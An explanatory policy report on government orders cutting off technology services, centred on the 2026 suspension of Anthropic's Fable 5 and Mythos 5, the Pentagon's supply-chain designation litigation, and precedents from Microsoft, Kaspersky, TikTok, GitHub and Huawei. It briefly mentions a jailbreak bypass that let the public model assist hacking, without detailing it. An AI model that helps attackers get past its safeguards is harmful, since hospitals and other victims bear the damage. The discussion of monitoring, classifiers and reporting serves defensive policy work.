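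Much would depend on why the court thought the government had acted. If the aim was to suppress ideas, the order would almost certainly fail. If the aim was to stop a tool from breaking into computers, the government would have to show that it had not restricted much more speech than necessary. It could probably defend a block on hacking requests, but would find it much harder to defend banning a foreign resident from using Fable 5 to write a letter.

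### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

When the June letter arrived, Anthropic was already suing the government in a dispute over the terms on which the Pentagon could use Claude. A judge describes the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He threatened to label it a "supply-chain risk" if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,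 publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The government more typically gives this label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

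Agencies reacted at different speeds. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on its AI platform, while the Pentagon's chief information officer gave military units 180 days. Unlike the June order, these measures did not stop the public from using Claude.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond. The law at issue in her court, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic planned any sabotage.

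The government made its written case in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. According to *Judge* (Huamani, 2026), its lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. Lin replied in her ruling that this was true of any vendor's model. She also noted that the Pentagon official who wrote the memo had told Anthropic two days later that they were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

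The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of the other designation. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

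The two rulings can both stand because they rest on different laws. The law before the D.C. Circuit, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk of sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The industry group CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), criticised the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk. The judges also disagreed about the Pentagon's stated fears, which Lin treated as a pretext but the D.C. Circuit majority found had "ample support".

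On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott.

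### Secret letters and due process

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before taking away something it has a legal right to. Lin applied this rule to the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit did the same in August 2026, in a case about Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court held that, without a specific reason for urgency, the government first had to tell the company about the planned listing, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

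Anthropic says it got a phone call a few hours before the June order, and that neither the call nor the letter explained the threat. BIS does not publish such letters, so customers may have no official document explaining why they have lost a service or for how long.

The government has a better claim to urgency here than it had in the Pentagon dispute. Fable 5 was open to the public, and anyone who knew the bypass could use it immediately, whereas the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for months after calling it a threat. The government could also cite a 1904 Supreme Court ruling that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. A court might therefore have accepted the sudden shutdown but required a prompt hearing afterwards.

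Even a company that wins on due process may not get its service restored. In the Hesai case, the D.C. Circuit sent the matter back to the Pentagon to correct its procedure and left the company on the list in the meantime.

### Did the June order continue the Pentagon dispute?

There are reasons to suspect that the June order against Anthropic was politically motivated. In February, Trump had threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. The administration was still fighting Anthropic in court when it imposed the order, and it gave no other developer such an order even though other models could reproduce Amazon's finding.

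The evidence for the government's stated reason is stronger. The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, issued the order a day after Amazon's warning, and officials lifted it once Anthropic had added a safeguard. They had also been working with the company on Mythos since April. If they had wanted to punish Anthropic, they could have kept the models offline much longer.

To win a retaliation claim, Anthropic would have to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the order. The government could then defend itself by proving it would have acted the same way anyway. In the Pentagon case, Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's views in the same posts that announced the punishment. Lin contrasted those posts with a 2026 case in which an appeals court excused a few hostile remarks because the order had a legitimate security basis. Lutnick's letter looks more like the order in the 2026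 case. The earlier quarrel may have made officials less patient with Anthropic, but the public evidence does not show that it caused the shutdown.

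## How fast does an ordered cutoff take effect?

A provider can carry out an order within hours, though a court may need more than a week to block one. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived. Governments usually take much longer to reach the point of sending such a letter.

The delay before a cutoff takes effect has four parts. Someone has to notice the danger, officials have to decide to cut off the service, they have to deliver a legally binding order to the company, and the company has to end actual use, including through resellers. Speed measured from the decision includes only the last two parts, but the victims of an attack have to wait through all four.

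Amazon warned officials in June 2026, two days after the models launched. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays a Reuters report, describes around 24 hours of talks involving the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, White House cyber director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials. If the decision came with Friday's 1 pm phone call to Anthropic, officials took most of a day to decide and about four more hours to deliver a binding order.

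### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

On Friday 18 July 2025 the EU adopted sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13%. They were part of the EU's 18th package against Russia, which the European Commission had proposed on 10 June. The sanctions took effect on 19 July. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2025), the EU gave companies no time to wind down their business with Nayara.

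Verma (2025), in *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner Nayara takes Microsoft to court over outage*, reports that Microsoft halted its services to Nayara on Tuesday 22 July, cutting employees off from Outlook email and Teams. Nayara said that Microsoft had given no notice and was also blocking access to Nayara's own data. The refiner turned to Rediff, an Indian email provider, so that employees could write to each other, but Rediff could not retrieve old messages from Microsoft's cloud (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*).

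The sanctions forbid anyone under EU jurisdiction to make "economic resources" available to Nayara, and under the Commission's guidance these can include services. Christakis (2025), a law professor in Grenoble, found no public evidence in *When Governments Pull the Plug* that the EU specifically told Microsoft to cut or restore the service. Christakis thinks Microsoft probably suspended the service first, because its European staff or subsidiaries may have helped provide it, and worked out afterwards what the law allowed. Microsoft therefore appears to have acted without a direct order, and may have gone further than EU law required.

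Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to restore the services, and on Monday 28 July a judge gave Microsoft two days to respond. Microsoft restored them before Wednesday's hearing, eight days after the cutoff. The company said it was in talks with the EU about "service continuity" (Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*, 2025). The judge closed the case without deciding who was right (Delhi High Court's *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation India Pvt Ltd & Anr*, 2025), though Nayara announced that the court had disposed of the case in its favour (Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*).

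The German software company SAP reacted more slowly to the same sanctions, suspending Nayara's support on 2 September, 45 days after they took effect. Nayara had spent 18 years fitting SAP's software to its accounts, supplies and plant maintenance, according to PTI's *Nayara vs SAP*. SAP blocked updates and technical help, but the programs Nayara had already installed apparently kept running.

Nayara's SAP software became less useful without updates. India changed its sales tax on 22 September, and Nayara told the Delhi High Court that it could not issue invoices because it could not download the update it needed. SAP replied that it had not released such an update to any company (Jha, *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*). The court refused to act urgently and did not order SAP's Indian subsidiary to restore the services until 2026, after finding the suspension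 illegal and in breach of contract (Jha, *EU sanctions cannot override contracts*).

### The ban on Kaspersky software

American officials feared that the Russian government could use Kaspersky's antivirus software to spy on people or sabotage their computers, because antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and regularly receives new instructions from its maker. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian federal agencies to find any Kaspersky software within 30 days and to start removing it within 90 days, though the public could still buy it.

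The Commerce Department later reviewed Kaspersky's other American sales after a referral from the Justice Department. Its *Final Determination* (2024) records that the department demanded documents from the company on 25 May 2022 and met its representatives that July and September. The department announced a ban on 20 June 2024, more than two years after demanding the documents and almost seven years after the order to federal agencies.

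The ban took effect in stages. From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could not sign new contracts with American customers for the banned products, but it could keep sending updates to existing customers until the start of 29 September, 101 days after the announcement. The department wanted to give people time to find alternatives, according to the National Law Review (2024). An antivirus program without updates soon misses new viruses, so an immediate cutoff would have exposed customers to other attackers.

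Even after September, nobody had to uninstall Kaspersky's software. The government only urged existing users to switch (Holland & Knight, 2024). The ban also covered other firms' products that contained Kaspersky's code. These were sometimes sold under another brand, so their users might not have known they had anything to replace.

Kaspersky did more than the ban required. It announced that it would start closing its American business on 20 July (International Trade Insights (2024)). In September, before the deadline for updates, it replaced its program on many customers' computers with UltraAV, another company's antivirus. Some customers were surprised to find a program they had not chosen. The replacement ended a lot of use that the government had let customers decide whether to continue.

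### The TikTok law

After courts blocked President Trump's 2020 attempt to ban TikTok, Congress passed a law that President Biden signed on 24 April 2024. It gave TikTok 270 days, until 19 January 2025, to separate from its Chinese owner, ByteDance, according to ABC News' *TikTok thanks Trump after it begins restoring service to US users* (2025). After that, app stores could no longer offer the app and hosting companies could no longer support it in the United States. These companies risked fines of up to $5,000 per user, which could in theory have reached $850 billion for TikTok's roughly 170 million American users.

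TikTok challenged the law instead of arranging a sale. The Supreme Court upheld it on Friday 17 January, two days before the deadline. The Biden administration said it would leave enforcement to Trump, who was taking office on Monday, but TikTok wanted a firmer assurance for the companies it depended on. Around 8:50 pm Eastern time on Saturday, TikTok began notifying users of a shutdown (KrASIA, *14 hours offline*). The app went offline that evening, hours before the law took effect (McCabe, 2025, *TikTok says it will 'go dark' on Sunday*).

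At about 10 am on Sunday, Trump promised an executive order to delay the ban and protect companies from liability (Clark, 2025, *TikTok Goes Dark, Restarts After Executive Order Commitment From Trump*). TikTok returned after about 14 hours offline (Allyn and Kim, 2025, *TikTok is back online in the U.S.*). The law was already in force and Trump was not yet president, so the companies supporting TikTok relied on his promise. Apple and Google were more cautious and kept the app out of their American stores until 13 February. Existing users could keep the app but could not update it (PPC Land, *TikTok shuts down in US as court backs ownership ban*).

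TikTok chose when to shut down and had a political reason to show users what they would lose. It told them in an on-screen message that Trump had offered to work on a solution. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how quickly the law would have ended use of the app if TikTok had resisted. But it shows that the operator of a hosted service with 170 million users can switch it off in an evening.

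### The timings compared

| Case | Noticing and deciding | Delivering a binding order | Ending use | Did the company act early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Warning two days after launch, then most of a day to decide | About 4 hours | Under 5 hours | No, it waited for the formal order |
| Microsoft and Nayara, July 2025 | More than 5 weeks from proposal to adoption | 1 day | 3 days | It acted without a direct order, but the sanctions were already in force |
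| Kaspersky, 2024 | Almost 7 years from the order to federal agencies | 30 days for new sales, 101 days for updates | No deadline for installed copies | Yes, it replaced many copies before the deadline |
| TikTok, January 2025 | More than 3½ years from the first attempted ban to the law | 270 days | One evening | Yes, by a few hours |

Anthropic, Microsoft and TikTok could all stop a service from their own servers or through a hosting company, and they needed hours at most once they decided to act. Microsoft probably spent most of its three days working out what to do about the sanctions. BIS can deliver an order just as quickly, and its 2025 letters to makers of chip-design software took effect without a notice period.

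Software on customers' own machines is slower to remove, because somebody has to find and replace each copy. A hosted model can also be slow to remove if an organisation has built it into its work. The Pentagon, for example, gave its units 180 days to stop using Claude.

Officials would move faster in an emergency than they did in the Kaspersky and TikTok cases. In those cases, governments and companies had time to argue, and officials allowed long grace periods because they feared future spying more than an attack under way. The June order is a better guide to an urgent decision, but it is only one case, and the officials who issued it already knew Anthropic and its models well.

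### A 48-hour attack

Suppose criminals start using a hosted model to break into hospitals' computers and cannot continue without it. If nobody intervenes, they will do 80% of the damage at a steady rate in the first 48 hours and the other 20% over the following ten days.

Nobody connects the attacks with the model for 36 hours. The other delays resemble those of June 2026: 20 hours to decide, four to deliver the order and five to end use. The total is 65 hours, by which time the criminals have done 81% of the damage. The table shows the result of shortening different parts of the delay.

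| Improvement | Hours until the model is offline | Damage already done |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 81% |
| Instant delivery and shutdown | 56 | 81% |
| Instant decision | 45 | 75% |
| Instant decision, delivery and shutdown | 36 | 60% |
| Noticing after 6 hours | 35 | 58% |
| Noticing after 6 hours and deciding in 4 | 19 | 32% |

Cutting the time it takes to notice the problem to six hours prevents slightly more damage than making all the other steps instant. A faster shutdown on its own prevents almost no damage, because the worst of it happens before the order arrives.

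This result assumes that noticing the attack takes 36 hours. If someone notices it within a few hours, deciding whether to order the cutoff becomes the longest delay. Deciding also took the longest in June, after Amazon raised the alarm. Anthropic said then that it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to a harmful result. Because officials were trying to prevent an attack, they could still act in time despite taking most of a day to decide.

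A provider that notices an attack can suspend the attackers' accounts without waiting for the government. An order saves time only if the provider does not know about the attack or refuses to act.

### What preparation can shorten

To notice misuse, a provider needs records of what its customers have done. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate jailbreaks, although it said this hurt its relations with customers. After the June order, Anthropic announced a team for round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks, and a programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne for researchers to submit them.

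These measures are most useful for finding a way past the safeguards before criminals use it. A hospital or bank may be the first to notice an attack in progress, and it has no reason to suspect a particular model. Anthropic also promised to send the government its threat reports before publishing them and to join a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. These arrangements could help investigators connect a victim's evidence with a provider's records, if both sides share them quickly.

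Officials could decide faster if they agreed in advance on who makes the decision, who tests the evidence and how severe a danger must be to justify a cutoff. Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks would help them agree on severity, but testers also need access to the model before the emergency so that they do not spend the first day setting up. Faster decisions will produce more mistakes. A short order that lapses unless officials renew it would limit the harm from those mistakes and still stop an attack that does most of its damage in two days.

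Delivering the order is the easiest part to prepare. Officials can draft it beforehand, keep a list of people at each provider who will answer at night, and send their evidence with the order. In June, the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence by the time the company shut the models down, so Anthropic had to guess which report had prompted the order.

To cut off a model quickly, a provider needs a current list of every route to it and a contact at each reseller who can close that reseller's route. The provider can rehearse a shutdown on a model that few people use. Customers who have built the model into their own systems need to know where it is and to have tested a substitute. In 2017, federal agencies got 30 days just to find their copies of Kaspersky software, and an existing inventory would have saved them that time.

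## How precisely can a cutoff hit its target?

A provider can switch off a service for everyone in an evening, but switching it off for only some users requires information about them that providers often lack. Governments usually define the targets of an order by nationality, location or ownership, and an online account doesn't reliably show any of these.

To open an account, people usually give an email address and perhaps a bank card, neither of which shows their citizenship. Location is easier to estimate because every connection comes from an internet (IP) address, which databases match to a country. But a user in Tehran can appear to be in Paris by using a virtual private network (VPN), and an engineer in Bangalore can appear to be in Ohio if their company sends all its traffic through its headquarters there. An IP address also doesn't show whether someone is a resident or a tourist.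 Ownership takes the most research. The US Treasury treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned people together own at least half of it, even if the company itself is on no list, so a provider may have to trace shareholders through several countries.

Business customers make the problem harder because their own software sends many of the requests. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their model names, aliases and fallback rules, since a program could still be set to call a withdrawn model under another name.

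### Why companies cut off too many people

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can fine a company that did not know it was serving a sanctioned customer. The maximum fine under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is more than $370,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Export-control penalties are similar. Wrongly blocking a customer usually costs a company no more than a refund.

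Actual fines are much lower. In 2020 Amazon paid about $135,000 to settle a case with a legal maximum penalty of more than $1 billion. Its screening software had missed orders from sanctioned places, including some addressed to "Krimea", a spelling it did not recognise. Microsoft paid OFAC almost $3 million in 2023 over 1,339 apparent violations, or about $2,200 each. But OFAC reduces penalties for companies that report their own mistakes and improve their screening, so even these reductions encourage companies to screen more strictly.

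### Slack and GitHub

On 19 December 2018 the workplace messaging service Slack updated the system it used to comply with American sanctions. Slack closed the accounts of users in Finland, Canada and the United States, according to SiliconANGLE's *US sanctions prompt Slack to close accounts* (2018). One user said she had lawfully visited Cuba many years earlier. Others, in Canada and Belgium, said they had only visited Iran.

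Two days later, Slack admitted in *An apology and an update* (2018) that it had closed a number of accounts by mistake. It denied blocking anyone for their nationality or ethnicity and said it held no such data. It had relied mainly on IP addresses and apparently treated an old connection from a sanctioned country as a sign that the user was based there. Slack restored most of the accounts and planned to block connections from sanctioned countries instead of closing accounts, so that travellers would regain access when they left. It would not tell reporters how many users it had affected (Associated Press' *Slack* (2018)), so its error rate is unknown.

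GitHub, where programmers store and share code, tried to limit its cutoff to certain services as well as certain people. In July 2019 it restricted private code collections and paid accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea but left public collections open. Its chief executive, Nat Friedman, said it had tried to do "no more than what is required by the law" (GeekWire). The company could leave some services open because the Treasury had already exempted them. OFAC's *Publication of Iran General License D-1* (2014), for example, announced a licence that lets companies provide Iranians with certain services and software for personal communication.

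In practice, the cutoff was less precise. GitHub used IP addresses and payment history to determine users' locations, and it gave some users no warning. One developer in Crimea could not download his data before losing access, according to TechSpot's *GitHub confirms it has blocked developers in Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea*. Users could regain access to a private code collection by making it public, but this exposed the code to everyone. *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community* describes how an Iranian student's blog post about working as a developer in Iran disappeared from GitHub's free web-hosting service. The Treasury's licence was meant to protect blogging, among other activities.

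In January 2021 GitHub announced that it had obtained a licence to offer Iranians its full service, including private and paid accounts. Friedman said this had taken two years of work with the government. GitHub was still seeking similar licences for Syria and Crimea.

### Adobe in Venezuela

In August 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13884, which froze the Venezuelan government's property. In October the design-software company Adobe told its Venezuelan users that it would close all their accounts at the end of the month and that the order prevented it from giving refunds. Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order* (2019) pointed out that the order covered the government's property, not business with private citizens.

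In a statement to PetaPixel (2019), Adobe interpreted the order as banning "almost all transactions and services" between American companies and people in Venezuela. The order's text was narrower but hard to apply. It covered companies that the government owned or controlled and anyone acting on the government's behalf, and Adobe could not easily tell whether a freelance designer in Caracas was working for a private business or a ministry.

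Within days Adobe decided it could give refunds after all and keep its portfolio website, Behance, open to Venezuelans (Thacker, 2019, *Adobe to refund Venezuelan users affected by US sanctions*). By the end of October it had a government licence to continue all its design and document services. Adobe promised to restore any lost access within a week and gave subscribers 90 free days. The order's text did not change in those three weeks. Venezuelans' access depended first on how Adobe interpreted the order and then on the licence.

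### Russia's attempt to block Telegram

A government that blocks a service on its own networks can also block others, even if it knows exactly which one it wants to stop. In April 2018 the Russian regulator Roskomnadzor began blocking the messaging app Telegram, which had refused to give the security service the keys to users' messages. Telegram moved its traffic to addresses rented from Amazon and Google. Roskomnadzor then blocked whole ranges of those companies' addresses, more than 15 million within days.

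Most of the addresses had nothing to do with Telegram. Shops, games and other messaging services stopped working for Russians because they used the same cloud companies, while Telegram remained available to most of its users. Russia lifted the ban in June 2020.

The same thing could happen with a hosted model, since Fable 5 also ran on Amazon's cloud. A foreign government that blocked cloud addresses to keep the model out could disrupt local businesses that had never used it. An order to the provider avoids this problem, because the provider can refuse requests for one model without affecting anything else on the same network.

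### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, then chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

Microsoft replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC itself. Both accounts could be true, because Microsoft could have disconnected one person while continuing to serve the court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial in June but would not explain how Khan had lost access, and the court declined to comment (heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal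 Court*).

Microsoft went further at a British parliamentary hearing in February 2026, where one of its vice-presidents, Hugh Milward, said the decision was the ICC's, "not Microsoft's" (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The company later apologised for an inaccuracy and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Microsoft returned to its earlier wording, which does not say who cut Khan off.

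Whoever did it, closing one account in an organisation with hundreds of staff was fairly precise. Others did more to isolate the court. Belshaw's *The International Criminal Court’s chief prosecutor has lost access to his email* quotes an Associated Press report that contractors and non-governmental organisations reduced their work for the court because they feared American penalties. In September 2026 the Dutch company ProcoliX, which supplied cloud services and secure email, dropped the court as a customer (CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026)), although the United States had not yet sanctioned the court itself. Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reported that by then the ICC had also stopped using Microsoft's software in preparation for wider sanctions, but Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США*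 (2026) reported that Microsoft had ended the relationship.

On 9 October 2026, the Treasury widened the sanctions by adding the whole court to its list (Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026)). The same day it issued four licences for exceptions, including one for certain dealings in telecommunications and business software (Mr. Sanctions). GitHub, by contrast, had waited about 18 months for its Iranian licence. Publishing exceptions along with the order is a simple way to reduce over-compliance, but these exceptions came too late to keep ProcoliX.

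Heise also relayed a report that Microsoft's lawyers had found a way to avoid such cases. They argued that Microsoft only provides a technical platform, so its customers must decide which of their employees may use it. Employers know their staff better than a cloud company does, but they may not want to enforce the sanction, and the Treasury might not accept that the provider has no responsibility.

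### When does a total shutdown become the safest choice?

The following example uses invented numbers. A provider has 100 million accounts, of which 70 million belong to foreign users and 30 million to Americans. The government forbids it to serve any foreign user. The provider earns $10 a month from each account and can screen accounts to try to tell the two groups apart.

If the screen misclassifies 2% of people in each group, it misses 1.4 million foreign users and blocks 600,000 Americans. The provider still serves 29.4 million Americans, who bring in $294 million a month, or $210 for each missed foreign user. If the provider expects to pay more than that in penalties per missed user, it would lose less by shutting down completely. The table compares this screen with a cruder one and a stricter one.

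| Screen | Foreign users missed | Americans blocked | Expected penalty per missed user above which shutdown is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong about 10% of each group | 7 million | 3 million | $39 |
| Wrong about 2% of each group | 1.4 million | 600,000 | $210 |
| Misses 0.1% of foreign users but blocks 20% of Americans | 70,000 | 6 million | $3,429 |

An expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it. This calculation counts each missed user as one violation. At the $2,200 per violation that Microsoft paid in 2023, the provider with the 2% screen should shut down if it expects the government to penalise more than about one missed user in ten. At the legal maximum of about $370,000, the threshold is one in 1,760. Executives who fear prison may not do this calculation.

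The strict screen shows why over-compliance makes commercial sense. If the expected penalty is $100 per missed user, the strict screen leaves the provider with $233 million a month after penalties, compared with $154 million under the 2% screen, even though it blocks ten times as many Americans.

The result changes if the government forbids service only to 100,000 accounts linked to a foreign intelligence agency, which the provider has to find among the 100 million. A screen that is wrong 2% of the time catches 98,000 of them and misses 2,000, but it also blocks almost 2 million innocent users, who make up about 95% of everyone blocked. The provider still keeps nearly 98 million customers, so a shutdown would be cheaper only if the expected penalty exceeded about $490,000 per missed user. An order against a small hidden group is therefore less likely to push a provider towards a total shutdown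 than an order against all foreigners, but more likely to produce many wrongful blocks.

The June order was closer to the first case. Anthropic could not verify nationality, so it did not have even a 2% screen. A perfect location check would still have missed foreigners living in the United States and blocked Americans on holiday abroad.

### Identity checks

A provider could ask users to prove their nationality by uploading an official document and a photograph of their face. This would be more accurate than checking IP addresses, but many Americans have no passport, and an ordinary driving licence does not prove citizenship. The deemed-export rule exempts permanent residents of the United States, but an Indian passport, for example, does not show whether its holder is one.

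Difficult cases take time to review. Suppose that all 30 million Americans in the example upload documents, that software cannot decide 1% of the cases, and that a person needs ten minutes to review each of those. The reviews would take 50,000 hours, or 25 working days for 250 reviewers, which is longer than the 18 days it took for Fable 5 to return.

The provider would also hold, or pay another company to hold, millions of identity documents that it could link to people's private conversations. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had attacked one of its contractors and may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Some people would rather stop using a chatbot than take that risk.

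For business accounts, the employer would have to check its own staff, and those checks can violate other laws. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of discriminating against non-citizens through its export-control checks. The company had asked permanent residents for foreign passports that it did not need.

Providers already run lighter checks. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring some organisations to submit one person's government ID before using its most advanced models through its API. This gives OpenAI someone to hold responsible, but it does not reveal the nationality of everyone who uses the organisation's software.

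### Trusted customers and narrower blocks

A list of trusted customers, like the one Lutnick approved for Mythos 5, avoids most of these checks. This works for a model with a few hundred vetted customers but would be impractical for one with hundreds of millions. It also favours organisations that officials already know. A small water company or an independent security researcher may need the model just as much as a large bank, but is less likely to be on the list. Even Lutnick's short list took two weeks. Preparing a list in advance would remove most of that delay, though someone would have to keep it up to date.

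A provider can block a single capability without knowing who its users are. If the danger is that a model can write attack code, a safety classifier can block those requests from everyone and still allow recipes and translations. It would also stop an American criminal, whom a nationality rule would let through. But a provider needs time to train and test a new classifier, and a cautious one also blocks harmless work, as Anthropic's new classifier did. It also reduces users' privacy, because software has to inspect every request and the provider may need to keep some requests to investigate misuse.

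Anthropic could not have complied with the June order this way, because Lutnick's letter restricted foreign access to the models for any purpose. An order that named the dangerous capability would have allowed a faster and more precise response. The provider could turn off that capability for everyone at once, restore it first for organisations on a prepared list, and check identity only for other people who ask for access. If 1% of the 30 million Americans in the example asked, the provider would need 300,000 documents instead of 30 million, and its 250 reviewers could settle the difficult cases in two hours.

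## How long do cutoffs last, and what do they achieve in that time?

A cutoff order can stay in force for years after its target has found replacements, and it can do lasting damage even if officials withdraw it within weeks. Both have happened in earlier cutoffs of American and European technology, which lasted from 34 days to several years. The long ones lost much of their effect before they ended.

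### The ban on supplies to ZTE

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, admitted in 2017 that it had illegally supplied American technology to Iran. It paid $892 million in penalties, and BIS suspended a seven-year ban on American supplies to the company as long as it kept to the settlement. BIS activated the ban on 15 April 2018 after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible.

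The ban covered even common electronic parts and commercial software and threatened to put ZTE out of business, according to *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018), by the law firm Wiley. ZTE depended on American chips and had no time to find others. On 9 May it told investors that its main operations had stopped. Four days later President Trump wrote that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, were working to get the company back into business.

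Under a settlement reached in June, BIS required ZTE to pay $1 billion within 60 days and to put another $400 million into escrow at an American bank within 90. ZTE also had to replace its management and accept a team of compliance specialists for ten years. The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 13 July, when ZTE made the escrow deposit (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, 2018). The ban had lasted 89 days, though Tomás (2018) describes it as seven years long.

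ZTE's revenue fell by about a fifth in 2018 and it lost roughly 7 billion yuan, mostly because of the penalty, but it was profitable again the next year. Bargaining ended the ban while it was still fully effective. The government got money, new managers at ZTE and the ability to keep threatening the company with the ban. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, BIS only suspended it, this time for ten years. If the aim was to punish ZTE and change its behaviour, 89 days were enough, but they would not have been enough to keep American technology away from the company, which could buy it again in July.

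### Huawei since 2019

Huawei, ZTE's larger Chinese rival, had a year to learn from this. Its annual report showed 167 billion yuan of inventory at the end of 2019, 73% more than a year earlier, and much of it was chips and other parts.

Citing national security, the Commerce Department put Huawei on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, on 16 May 2019, which meant American companies needed a licence to supply it. Within days the department issued a temporary general licence that let companies keep supporting existing Huawei phones and networks. The licence was supposed to last 90 days, but the department kept renewing it until August 2020, partly because small American phone companies in rural areas used Huawei equipment.

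The first loss customers noticed was that of Google's apps. Existing Huawei phones kept them, but new models, starting with the Mate 30 in September 2019, came without the Play Store, Maps or Gmail. This hurt Huawei badly in Europe but hardly at all in China, where Google's services were already unavailable. Huawei's total revenue still rose in both 2019 and 2020.

The original blacklist rule barely affected TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made the phone chips Huawei designed. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment, and TSMC stopped deliveries that September. Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, and its consumer business shrank by half. Huawei also sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, so that Honor could buy parts freely. The cutoff therefore reached its full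 effect about two years after it began.

Licences softened the US cutoff of Huawei. The Commerce Department approved licences for $61 billion of supplies to the company in less than six months, according to figures a congressional committee released in 2021. Some approved sales may never have taken place. Qualcomm could sell Huawei chips for 4G phones but not for 5G, and Intel could sell it laptop processors until the department revoked those licences in May 2024.

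Meanwhile, Huawei developed replacements. It introduced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019, and in 2024 released a version that no longer ran Android apps. In August 2023 it began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced chip made in China by SMIC. Huawei's revenue reached 862 billion yuan in 2024, close to its 2020 record.

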